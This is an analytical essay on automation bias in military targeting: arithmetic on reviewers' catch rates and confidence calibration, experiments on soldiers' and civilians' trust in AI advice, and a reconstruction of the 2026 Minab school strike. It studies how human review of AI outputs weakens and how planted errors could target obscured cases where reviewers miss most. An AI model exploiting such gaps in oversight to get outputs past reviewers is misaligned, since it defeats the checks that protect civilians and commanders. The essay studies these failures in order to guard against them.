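Suppose a system is wrong 5 per cent of the time and its reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong, the reviewers catch 40, and 10 pass. The headquarters then buys a system that is wrong only 2 per cent of the time. Because its record is so good, the reviewers check less carefully and catch only 20 per cent of its errors. Now 20 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, the reviewers catch 4, and 16 pass. The more accurate system therefore leads to worse decisions, because more errors pass review.

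The headquarters could easily misread this, because it knows only about the false outputs that its reviewers caught, and that number has fallen from 40 to 4. Errors would seem to have dropped by nine-tenths, when they had dropped by three-fifths and more of them were getting past review.

The better system lets fewer errors pass only if the share of errors that reviewers miss grows by a smaller factor than the error rate shrinks. In symbols, the new catch rate has to satisfy

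*c*(new) > 1 − [*e*(old) ÷ *e*(new)] × [1 − *c*(old)].

In the example, the error rate fell by a factor of 2.5, so the new system is an improvement only if reviewers miss less than 50 per cent of its errors, compared with the 20 per cent they missed before. Under the old arrangement, 1 per cent of outputs were errors that passed review, so a system that is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time would do better even if nobody reviewed its outputs.

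A reviewer who catches false outputs can also reject correct ones. If she rejects a share *r* of the correct outputs, (1 − *e*) × *r* of all outputs are lost this way. Suppose the old system's watchful reviewers rejected 10 per cent of its correct outputs, while the new system's relaxed reviewers reject 1 per cent.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| False outputs | 50 | 20 |
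| False outputs caught | 40 | 4 |
| False outputs passed | 10 | 16 |
| Correct outputs wrongly rejected | 95 | about 10 |

The new arrangement lets through 6 more false outputs but saves about 85 correct ones, so the old arrangement is better only if passing one false output does more harm than wrongly rejecting about 14 correct ones. Many people would say it does when a false output may lead to a strike on a clinic. But when the output is a warning that an engine is about to fail, a needless inspection does little harm and rejecting a correct warning can lead to the loss of an aircraft, so the army should want its reviewers to reject very few of these warnings.

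The catch rate can also fall even if reviewers stay just as careful. Suppose that 40 of the old system's 50 errors were obvious, such as a barn labelled as a tank, and the reviewers caught all of them, while the other 10 were plausible and all passed. Developers then remove 30 of the obvious errors. The new system makes 20 errors, and the reviewers catch the 10 obvious ones. The catch rate has fallen from 80 to 50 per cent, but the same 10 errors pass. Kahn and colleagues observe that current AI errors are often plausible but false outputs, which suggests that part of any fall in the catch rate will come from a change in the mix of errors.

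The formula covers only the outputs that somebody reviews. A rocket truck that the classifier missed produces no label to check, so testers who want to include such misses have to count "nothing here" as an output too. A headquarters may also respond to a better system by processing more candidates. At a pass rate of 1 per cent, going from 1,000 candidates a day to 5,000 raises the number of errors from 10 a day to 50, and each reviewer has less time to catch them.

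### What a good record does to vigilance

The example assumed a fall from 80 to 20 per cent. The main support for the direction of that change comes from a review of earlier studies, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017). The review found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied between high and low. Kahn and colleagues conclude from this that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely.

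That conclusion goes further than the comparison supports. An aid that is sometimes good and sometimes bad differs from a constantly good one in both consistency and average accuracy, and either difference could explain the result. A user who regularly sees an aid fail has reason to keep checking it. The headquarters in the example moved from a system with a steady accuracy of 95 per cent to one with a steady 98 per cent, and the finding does not directly cover that change.

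Researchers also disagree about when vigilance falls. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, reports that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for the operator's attention. Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks as well, typically when people were making a diagnosis and the answer was hard to verify. They suggest that the deciding factor is mental load, whether from many tasks or one difficult one.

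Military targeting fits both accounts. Deciding what a building is used for resembles diagnosis because the analyst infers something hidden from indirect signs, and checking the answer can take days. She may also be watching several feeds late in a long shift. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch an error by a generally reliable system under those conditions.

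The size of the effect in a headquarters is much less certain. Lyell and Coiera describe the research as fragmented and note that few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition. Kahn and colleagues say there is little behavioural research on military users. People also differ in ways that are hard to predict. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency scale caught more of the automation's failures than those who scored low.

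Varying accuracy can keep users alert only if they see the failures. The accuracy of military systems varies with weather and terrain, and in the studies that Lyell and Coiera reviewed, varying accuracy was associated with fewer errors. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps noticed when an algorithm got worse with the weather because they could compare its labels with the pictures. A wrong judgement about a building's purpose is much harder to see. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) warns that reports on the effects of an operation come back through the same data systems that informed the decision, so commanders infer the outcome instead of observing it. The essay is an opinion piece and offers no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. If the database lists a clinic as a depot, the assessment after the strike may read "depot destroyed", and the error is recorded as a success.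 A system whose accuracy varies could then appear constantly accurate to its users.

None of this is a reason to prefer less accurate software. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports an experiment in which people made more accurate decisions on difficult tasks with a high-reliability aid than with a low-reliability aid or no aid. On easy tasks, the aids made no difference. In medicine, *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reports that most research shows better overall performance with decision-support systems, although users often fail to recognise the new errors these systems introduce. People can become less vigilant and still make better decisions if the improvement in the software outweighs the decline in their checking.

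### Why reliability does not travel

A reliability figure is an average over the cases in the test. Suppose testers try a classifier on 900 images of open country, where it is right 99 per cent of the time, and 100 images of towns, where it is right 80 per cent of the time. It gets 971 of the 1,000 right, and the supplier reports an accuracy of 97 per cent. If the fighting then moves into a city, the same classifier will be right about 80 per cent of the time.

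In that case, an officer could have learned the lower figure beforehand by asking for the breakdown. If the testers never included a type of terrain, no such figure exists, and the 97 per cent gives her little help in guessing how well the classifier will do there.

A classifier's labels can stay correct but become less useful against a new enemy. If one army moves its rockets in large military trucks, a "military truck" label is a useful clue to where the rockets are. If the next opponent uses ordinary delivery vans, even with no intent to deceive, the classifier may still label military trucks perfectly, but the label may be almost useless for finding rockets.

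Reliability is also specific to a task. Testers can establish that a classifier counts vehicles well, but if staff then use the counts to judge whether a building is a barracks, they are relying on an inference the test did not examine. This shift in use can be gradual, because the program and its users stay the same. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from a case study that gaps between what users believe a system can do and what it can actually do contribute to automation bias and may lead to harm.

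The danger is greatest when a system becomes less reliable but reviewers trust it as much as before. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a usually reliable model being used on a patient unlike those in its training data. The model may still predict with high confidence that the risk of cancer is low, and a busy clinician may then stop considering alternatives. In the formula, the error rate has jumped while the catch rate remains at the low level that the good record encouraged. If snow raised the better system's error rate from 2 to 20 per cent, and reviewers still caught only a fifth of the errors, 160 false outputs in every 1,000 would pass.

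### What a confidence score means

A model's confidence score is not a reliable warning of error, because it often does not fall when the input is unfamiliar. A typical classifier computes a number for each label on its list and then rescales the numbers so that they add up to 1. If the only labels are "rocket truck", "tank" and "car", it has to divide the whole score among those three, even for a picture of a water tanker. "Rocket truck" might get 0.9 simply because the tanker looks even less like a tank or a car.

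To check whether the scores match reality, testers can collect, say, 1,000 labels with scores close to 0.9 and count how many are correct. If about 900 are, the scores are well calibrated at that level. If only 700 are, the model is overconfident, and developers can correct the display to show 0.7 instead. Testers repeat the check at other levels because a model can be overconfident at 0.9 and well calibrated at 0.6. Lee and See use "calibration" differently, for the match between a person's trust and a machine's abilities. An officer who follows the scores exactly will still rely on the system too much if the scores are too high.

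Calibration depends on conditions just as reliability does. Suppose testers calibrated a classifier on pictures in which half the vehicles were rocket trucks. Among the vehicles that scored 0.9, rocket trucks outnumbered the others by nine to one. In the field, only one vehicle in 100 is a rocket truck, so there are 99 other vehicles for each rocket truck, where the test had one. Even if every type of vehicle looks as it did in the test, the group that scores 0.9 will contain 9 rocket trucks for every 99 other vehicles, and a "rocket truck" label with that score will be right about 8 per cent of the time.

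When a language model writes "high confidence" in a summary, those words are generated text like the rest of the summary. They are informative only if testers have checked how often the model's "high confidence" statements turn out to be true.

Displaying a confidence value may not help users much. In an experiment on managing uncrewed vehicles, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that showing people the automation's confidence did not make their use of it more accurate, speed up their decisions or reduce their workload. Some earlier studies had found that graded alarms, which indicate how likely a problem is, worked better than simple on-off ones. A possible reason for the difference, according to the paper, is that participants in the earlier studies were also doing another task, so they may have felt they had less time to check the advice and relied more on the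 stated confidence. If that is right, officers under time pressure would be the most likely to be misled by an uncalibrated score, because they would rely on it most.

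## What experiments show about over-trust and under-trust

Researchers can count how often people catch a machine's errors only if they know which outputs are false. They seldom know this in real operations, so they build simplified tasks in which they control the advice and know the right answer. Several such experiments have a military theme, and some used cadets or other military personnel.

### Knowledge of AI and the willingness to change an answer

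The largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), had 9,000 adult participants, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They first learned which features to look for and practised on five pictures, with feedback after each. They then judged ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden.

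After most of these ten answers, participants received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst. They read that this adviser was either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their first answer, and they changed about 23 per cent of the answers on which they received advice.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining familiarity, experience and a short knowledge quiz. Their statistical model predicts that people with the lowest score change their answer 20 per cent of the time after AI advice. The predicted rate rises to 25 per cent for people with a moderate score and falls to 16 per cent for people with the highest score. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about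 a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

This measure does not separate over-trust from good sense, because it counts a change the same whether it follows correct or wrong advice. The fall at the top of the scale could mean that well-informed people resist bad advice, ignore good advice, or both.

The 16 per cent figure is also less reliable than the other two. The published coefficients give that figure for a perfect score of 1, but nobody in the sample scored above 0.9, and at 0.9 they give about 19 per cent. The best-informed participants therefore probably changed their answers about as often as the least informed.

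Other factors had modest effects. People switched about 3 percentage points more often in harder rounds, and less than 2 points more often when the AI was described as extensively tested. They followed a well-tested human slightly more readily than a well-tested algorithm, but preferred the algorithm when both were still in testing.

A later experiment with cadets casts doubt on Horowitz and Kahn's argument that the public was a reasonable substitute for the fairly junior personnel who would identify aircraft in practice.

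### How often cadets followed wrong advice

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they looked only at AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide.

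| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Predicted rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The second and third rows describe nearly the same mistakes with different denominators. The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. About half the advice was wrong, so counting only the wrong-advice rounds roughly doubles both figures. The 8.3 and 18.2 per cent come from a regression on the wrong-advice rounds that also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI.

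The higher pair comes closer to showing what a headquarters needs to know: how often people go along with a system when it is wrong. But it still includes participants whose first answer already matched the wrong advice, so the advice could not have caused their error.

Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right and civilians 52 per cent. If each group's first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, cadets gave up a correct answer about one time in ten when the AI contradicted it, and civilians about one time in three. These are only rough estimates because the timed rounds were harder than the practice.

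The last row of the table needs more caution. Kahn and colleagues label it algorithm aversion, which they describe as the rejection of correct advice. They write that they selected rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals match those for all the easier rounds with AI advice. The row must therefore include people whose first answer was correct and agreed with the advice, so they had nothing to change.

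Cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds. If all 229 cases without a switch were rejections, they would have rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten. But if their accuracy again matched their practice scores, cadets started with a wrong answer in about 59 of those rounds and kept it in about 30, or roughly half. The same calculation for civilians gives about four-fifths. Small changes in the assumed accuracy change these estimates a lot, so they do not establish that cadets are less averse to algorithms than civilians. But they undermine the paper's conclusions that aversion is equally common in both groups and much more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues say that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

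### Why the cadets did better

The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians is better supported, although it rests on only 20 cases. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the predicted rate is 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians.

Differences in skill could explain part of the gap. The civilians averaged 52 per cent in practice, and guessing between two answers would give about 50 per cent, so many of them were probably close to guessing. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five pictures are a crude test of skill, so the adjustment may be incomplete.

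The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. This reply addresses people's ability to do the task better than it addresses their willingness to follow an AI. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 volunteered, for a very small amount of course credit.

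In the regression, attending West Point significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice, but AI background and trust in AI did not. This gives little support to AI education as an explanation, although the cadets averaged 0.41 on the index of AI background and the civilians 0.25. The cause might instead be general military training, the kind of person the academy admits, or greater effort on a test that the cadets' course director had asked them to take. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to assign some cadets to it at random, or at least test the same cadets before and after it.

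More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while the civilians leaned towards agreeing. Yet the cadets were more likely than the civilians to find AI exciting and to think it had many beneficial uses. Liking AI in general apparently did not stop them from doubting a particular answer.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the text described the adviser, whether AI or human, as extensively tested. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is sensible to rely more on a tested system. In the experiment, however, chance decided whether the advice was right, so the cadets relied more on an adviser that was no more accurate. A supplier's exaggerated claim about testing could have the same effect on people who respond responsibly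 to such claims.

### When nobody can check the answer

People deferred far more in two experiments where they had nothing to check the advice against. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants eight greyscale pictures of places, each for about two-thirds of a second. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

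A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. The participant answered again, decided whether to fire a missile, and repeated the procedure 12 times. The researchers had reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but nobody learned during the task whether an answer was correct.

In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases in which the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67.3 per cent. Decisions about whether to fire changed at similar rates. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent for first answers to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent.

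The robot's appearance had little effect on whether people changed their answers. Online participants reversed 67.9 per cent of their answers when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65.1 per cent when a plain machine disagreed by text. Their own uncertainty mattered more. People who changed their answers had been less confident in them at first than people who kept them.

Participants who deferred to the robot had no evidence that it was good at the task. Online, they rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, although its answers were random. This is an example of assumed reliability, or treating a system as dependable for a task without evidence that it is. Still, deferring was not obviously irrational, because someone who barely remembers a picture loses little by taking a second opinion if that opinion is any good.

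Random agreement from the robot also raised participants' confidence, by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. In a headquarters, an analyst might pass on a wrong identification more confidently because a second system had repeated it, even if that system had no information about the case.

Holbrook and colleagues used non-military samples and did not try to copy a military procedure, so their results do not show that officers reverse two-thirds of their targeting decisions on a machine's advice. But the officer deciding what the imagined building is used for is in some ways closer to these participants than to the cadets in the easier rounds, because she has no guide that would settle the question in seconds. Kahn and colleagues left the harder aircraft rounds out of their bias count because a feature was hidden and participants could not verify the advice either.

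### Caution when civilians may die

Two experiments that came closer to real targeting mainly found under-trust. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, reports testing a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. It found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and contrasts this with the widespread fear of automation bias.

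Hesitation in such cases may still be right. A mistaken strike does more harm when many civilians are nearby, so an officer should want better evidence before approving a strike there.

Participants were less averse to the system when it explained its recommendations, and the researchers say the explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Lower aversion helps if the recommendations are sound, but a persuasive explanation could get a false recommendation approved. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

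Senior American officers also express conditional trust in AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions, such as those in an escalating crisis. The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge descriptions of systems whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers trust.

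The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise, when a human kept some control and when there was international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the mission's success. Lushenko says this contradicts earlier claims that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. *Trust but verify*, an earlier commentary (Lushenko, 2024), reported that service members generally questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal power.

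The survey measured trust but did not observe whether officers relied on the systems. Lushenko also acknowledges that trust may be partly a performance. Leaders set a unit's norms, and subordinates may adopt a system because others expect them to. An officer could therefore say on a survey that she wants human control and still, at her next posting, approve whatever the system proposes.

### Months with the same adviser

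Most of these tests lasted minutes, but soldiers may work with one system for months. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months in a command-and-control simulation. The adviser was a talking robot for 41 of them and a human doing the same job for the other 21.

At the end, each cadet faced an invented war dilemma with five options. These ranged from saving all the civilians and losing all the soldiers (about 6 million deaths) to saving the soldiers and losing the civilians (about 4 million deaths). The cadet chose an option, received advice to minimise total deaths, chose again, received the opposite advice to minimise civilian deaths, and made a final choice.

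After the first advice, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The share was almost the same whether the advice came from the robot (20 of 41) or the human (10 of 21). After the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original answer. Of all 62 cadets, about a third ended with a choice that protected civilians more than their first, and only one ended with a choice that protected them less.

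The researchers had written both recommendations, and neither added a new fact about the dilemma. Each drew attention to a different consideration, and many cadets followed the recommendation they received. Several wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, yet as a group, cadets advised by the robot were swayed as much as those advised by the human. Very few wrote that they had simply done what the adviser said, so a reader of their explanations might have underestimated the adviser's influence.

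Every cadet received advice, always in the same order, so some of the change in their answers may have come from being asked the same question three times. The groups were also too small to rule out a moderate difference between robot and human advisers. The question had no correct answer, so the experiment measured how much the advice influenced cadets, not whether it led them into error.

### From a calm test to a headquarters

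Kahn and colleagues present the cadet result as initial evidence that, with training and habituation, military users can work with AI safely and effectively. Sceptics can accept the measurements and still doubt that they apply to real operations. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the entire survey, and a wrong answer had no consequences. The survey did not reproduce the pressures on an officer who is near the end of a shift, has already approved a hundred recommendations and has a superior who wants the list finished. Wood and colleagues list further objections to decision-support systems that the aircraft task did not examine, such as action bias, the tendency to act rather than wait.

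The aircraft, robot and dilemma experiments may also understate over-reliance in practice, because participants had to commit to an answer before receiving advice. Users of the Maven Smart System typically see the yellow box first and then decide whether it is right, so they may not have formed a view of their own that it could contradict.

Half the aircraft advice was wrong, and participants had not seen a long run of correct advice that might have made them less careful. The experiment therefore did not test whether cadets would still catch errors after 500 correct recommendations in a row. It also could not detect errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

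Some of these differences might have the opposite effect. Real officers have legal duties, colleagues to consult and strong reasons to avoid killing the wrong people. The Israeli participants also became more cautious as the expected harm rose. The experiments cannot show which influence is stronger, because none of them followed analysts or officers through their ordinary work.

Rules may also matter more than individual psychology. Kahn and colleagues discuss early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to approve targets proposed by Lavender. They think those reports are probably incorrect and attribute how the system was used to the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. They also warn that standard procedures could call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants. A well-trained officer following such a procedure would pass on errors even if she had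 no bias herself, and testing individual cadets would not reveal the problem. Kahn and colleagues therefore suggest experiments with whole teams, and they also suggest further studies of sergeants and later-career officers.

The experiments provide the least evidence about manipulation. In the aircraft and robot studies, chance determined which advice was wrong. Tossell and colleagues wrote their advice to push cadets in a particular direction, but gave everyone the same text. None of these researchers let an opponent study the participants and decide when to mislead them.

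Reviewers could accept a much larger share of planted errors than of random ones. Suppose that they accept 5 per cent of false labels on clear pictures and 38 per cent on obscured ones, and that nine in ten pictures are clear. They would then accept about 8 per cent of errors that fall at random, close to the cadets' predicted rate, but 38 per cent of false labels that an opponent plants only on obscured pictures.

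## Reliability taken for granted in the Minab strike and earlier accidents

The experiments mostly tested people one at a time, but a headquarters divides its work among many people, and each relies on checks that others are supposed to have made. Planners accept a record because an intelligence agency supplied it, and a commander accepts a target because the planners proposed it. An organisation can therefore take a system's reliability for granted even if none of its members overestimates the software.

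### Patriot, the Vincennes and Belgrade

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery fired in self-defence. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry report found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

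In its 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, looked for causes beyond the crews. The software ran largely automatically, as a heavy missile attack would require, and the army had trained operators to trust it. But Iraq fired few missiles while coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions, so even a rare misclassification was likely to kill someone. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in earlier exercises, and nobody had fixed it. The board also criticised the general assumption that units shared the same information about what was in the air, when a Patriot battery could be isolated from other units.

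More trust in the machine might have prevented the USS *Vincennes* from shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, which killed 290 people. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis system recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Aegis did not declare the aircraft an airliner, so the inquiry supports a narrower claim than Kahn and colleagues' statement that the system had correctly identified it. Crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending and had sent a military code. He was fighting Iranian gunboats and had only minutes to decide. The large displays in front of him did not show altitude, so he depended on his crew's reports. The inquiry concluded that he might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

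The closest precedent for the Minab strike involved no AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly concluded that a building in Belgrade was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was the Chinese embassy, and an airstrike on it killed three Chinese citizens. The New York Times (2026) reports that military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were spread thin.

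### The strike and the evidence about it

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. According to Just Security, between 170 and 264 pupils were present.

Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to nearly 200. Drop Site News spoke with teachers, parents and first responders and counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said at least 175 people died, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) instead gives a total of at least 168 people killed, more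 than 100 of them under the age of 12.

President Trump at first blamed Iran. On 5 March Reuters reported that an initial US military investigation had found that US forces were likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), assigned a fuller investigation to an Air Force general from outside the command. The general submitted a report in April, but the Pentagon has not released it.

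In mid-October, The Straits Times reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to hold the Pentagon's report on the school strike until after the November midterms at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft has similar language. As of early December, no outlet appears to have said that the report had been released.

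Almost everything known about events inside the US military therefore comes from anonymous sources. The fullest reconstruction, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, is a Bloomberg story published by the Los Angeles Times. It draws on officials directly involved in the investigation. CNN has published a partly different account, also from unnamed sources. Many other outlets repeat one of these two accounts, so their agreement adds little support. The sources may also have reasons to shift blame between the intelligence agencies, the commanders and the software.

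The military has also not taken a step that would have produced more evidence. After a strike, analysts normally assess the damage in three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit the intended target and what it damaged. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the Pentagon had not ordered this third stage by early July. A US official told him that the outside investigation was meant to replace it, but one of his sources said both could have gone ahead at the same time.

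Cohen's sources also said that Centcom had shared what investigators learned in interviews with only a handful of officers. Commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have used that information to avoid the same mistake.

### The building and its record

The site's physical history is the best-supported part of the story, because several organisations have examined satellite images of it. In 2013 the building belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. By 2016 a fence separated it from the rest of the base. The New York Times found that the watchtowers near the building had gone, three public entrances had opened, and the walls had been painted blue and pink. In Bloomberg's images, the dividing walls and entrances appear finished by 2017, and a soccer pitch and play markings are visible in 2018.

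The school remained close to military buildings. An Associated Press assessment, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), placed it within the same walled compound as the Guard base. According to Yeniçağ's *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş*, Cooper told Congress that it stood on an active missile base. Legal experts cited in Newser's *Outdated data may be behind US strike on school* said that being near a Guard facility does not by itself make a school a lawful target. The location helps to explain how an old label for the whole compound could have still been applied to a building that was no longer part of it.

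People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the DIA's target coding still labelled the building a military target when the agency passed the data to Centcom, and that officers there used the data to set the strike's coordinates.

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, also a Bloomberg story, reports that an analyst recorded changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool was not linked to the official targeting database, and the remark never reached commanders. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst saw that the building looked like a school and told one other person. The two accounts may describe the same analyst. Bloomberg's sources said that analysts reviewed the building several times in later years but that nobody corrected the database.

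That database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), holds basic intelligence on installations and forces around the world. It dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in changes. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. The Pentagon plans to replace it with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which automates more of the work, but the replacement is years behind schedule. Both systems are in use, and US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 still treats MIDB as authoritative.

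According to the same doctrine, MIDB is the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists. A building that MIDB records as a naval facility is therefore unlikely to appear on a no-strike list drawn from MIDB. If staff compared the Minab target with that list, they were partly checking the database against itself, and even a careful check would have been unlikely to find a match.

Records this old were a known problem. In the mid-2010s, some US targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts to update it by hand. A similar effort that began in 2017, to update several thousand targets in North Korea, took more than a year. At an assumed rate of 3,000 targets a year, or about eight a day, updating 1,000 targets would take four months. The DIA had given Iran's navy less attention than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea, so a record like Minab's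 was likely to be old.

### From the record to the strike

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg, reports that talks with Iran collapsed shortly beforehand, which left only days to assess and approve the targets. If one board had reviewed 1,000 targets around the clock for five days, it would have had about seven minutes for each. The military had chosen many of these sites years earlier, so that may have been enough time if the earlier work was sound.

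The Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list. When staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets, its record still had the old, mistaken classification. The site came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. People involved in the investigation said that Maven had saved hours of work by reducing to several minutes much of the process of assembling lists and judging how well targets served the operation's aims. They did not say that staff had reviewed each site in a few minutes, or that Maven had classified the school as military.

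*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual practice, in which people review each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. They can send anything odd to computer-vision software that compares old and new images. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone asked for such a comparison at Minab. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that Centcom reviewed its targets, but that nobody has established whether this included an optional vetting process. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that leaving out vetting for an opening-day attack would be "unthinkable".

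CNN's sources described a more direct warning. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts prompting users to re-verify old information. That information came from MIDB and MARS, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Common Dreams reports that senior officers also received messages that the intelligence behind the target list "needed to be re-vetted". They approved the strikes anyway. Two of CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

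Analysts had tried to update the records before the war but ran out of time. They started with mobile and more threatening targets and left fixed sites until later. This order makes sense for finding targets, because a missile launcher's position may be wrong within hours while a building stays where it is. But a building's use can change, and a ten-year-old record won't show any change since then.

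### The civilian-harm team

Nobody from Centcom's civilian-harm team reviewed the site. In 2022, after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, the Pentagon had launched a department-wide programme to reduce such harm. Civilian-harm teams map where civilians live and work and suggest ways to attack that are less dangerous to them. They also help to compile no-strike lists and check that targets are military, according to Michigan Public (2026).

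Hegseth cut the civilian protection programme by about 90 per cent in 2025, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Centcom later replaced a handful of the staff it had lost, Straight Arrow News reports. All the top commanders Hegseth polled about the cuts wanted to keep the programme intact (Rose and Allam, 2026, *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*). By August the Pentagon was considering restoring part of the programme.

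Officials involved in the investigation gave two reasons why the team did not review the school. The team had too few people, and somebody had decided not to involve it in planning. Its review had become routine but was never mandatory. An organisation can easily lose such a check without noticing, because the approval process still runs without it and no required document is missing.

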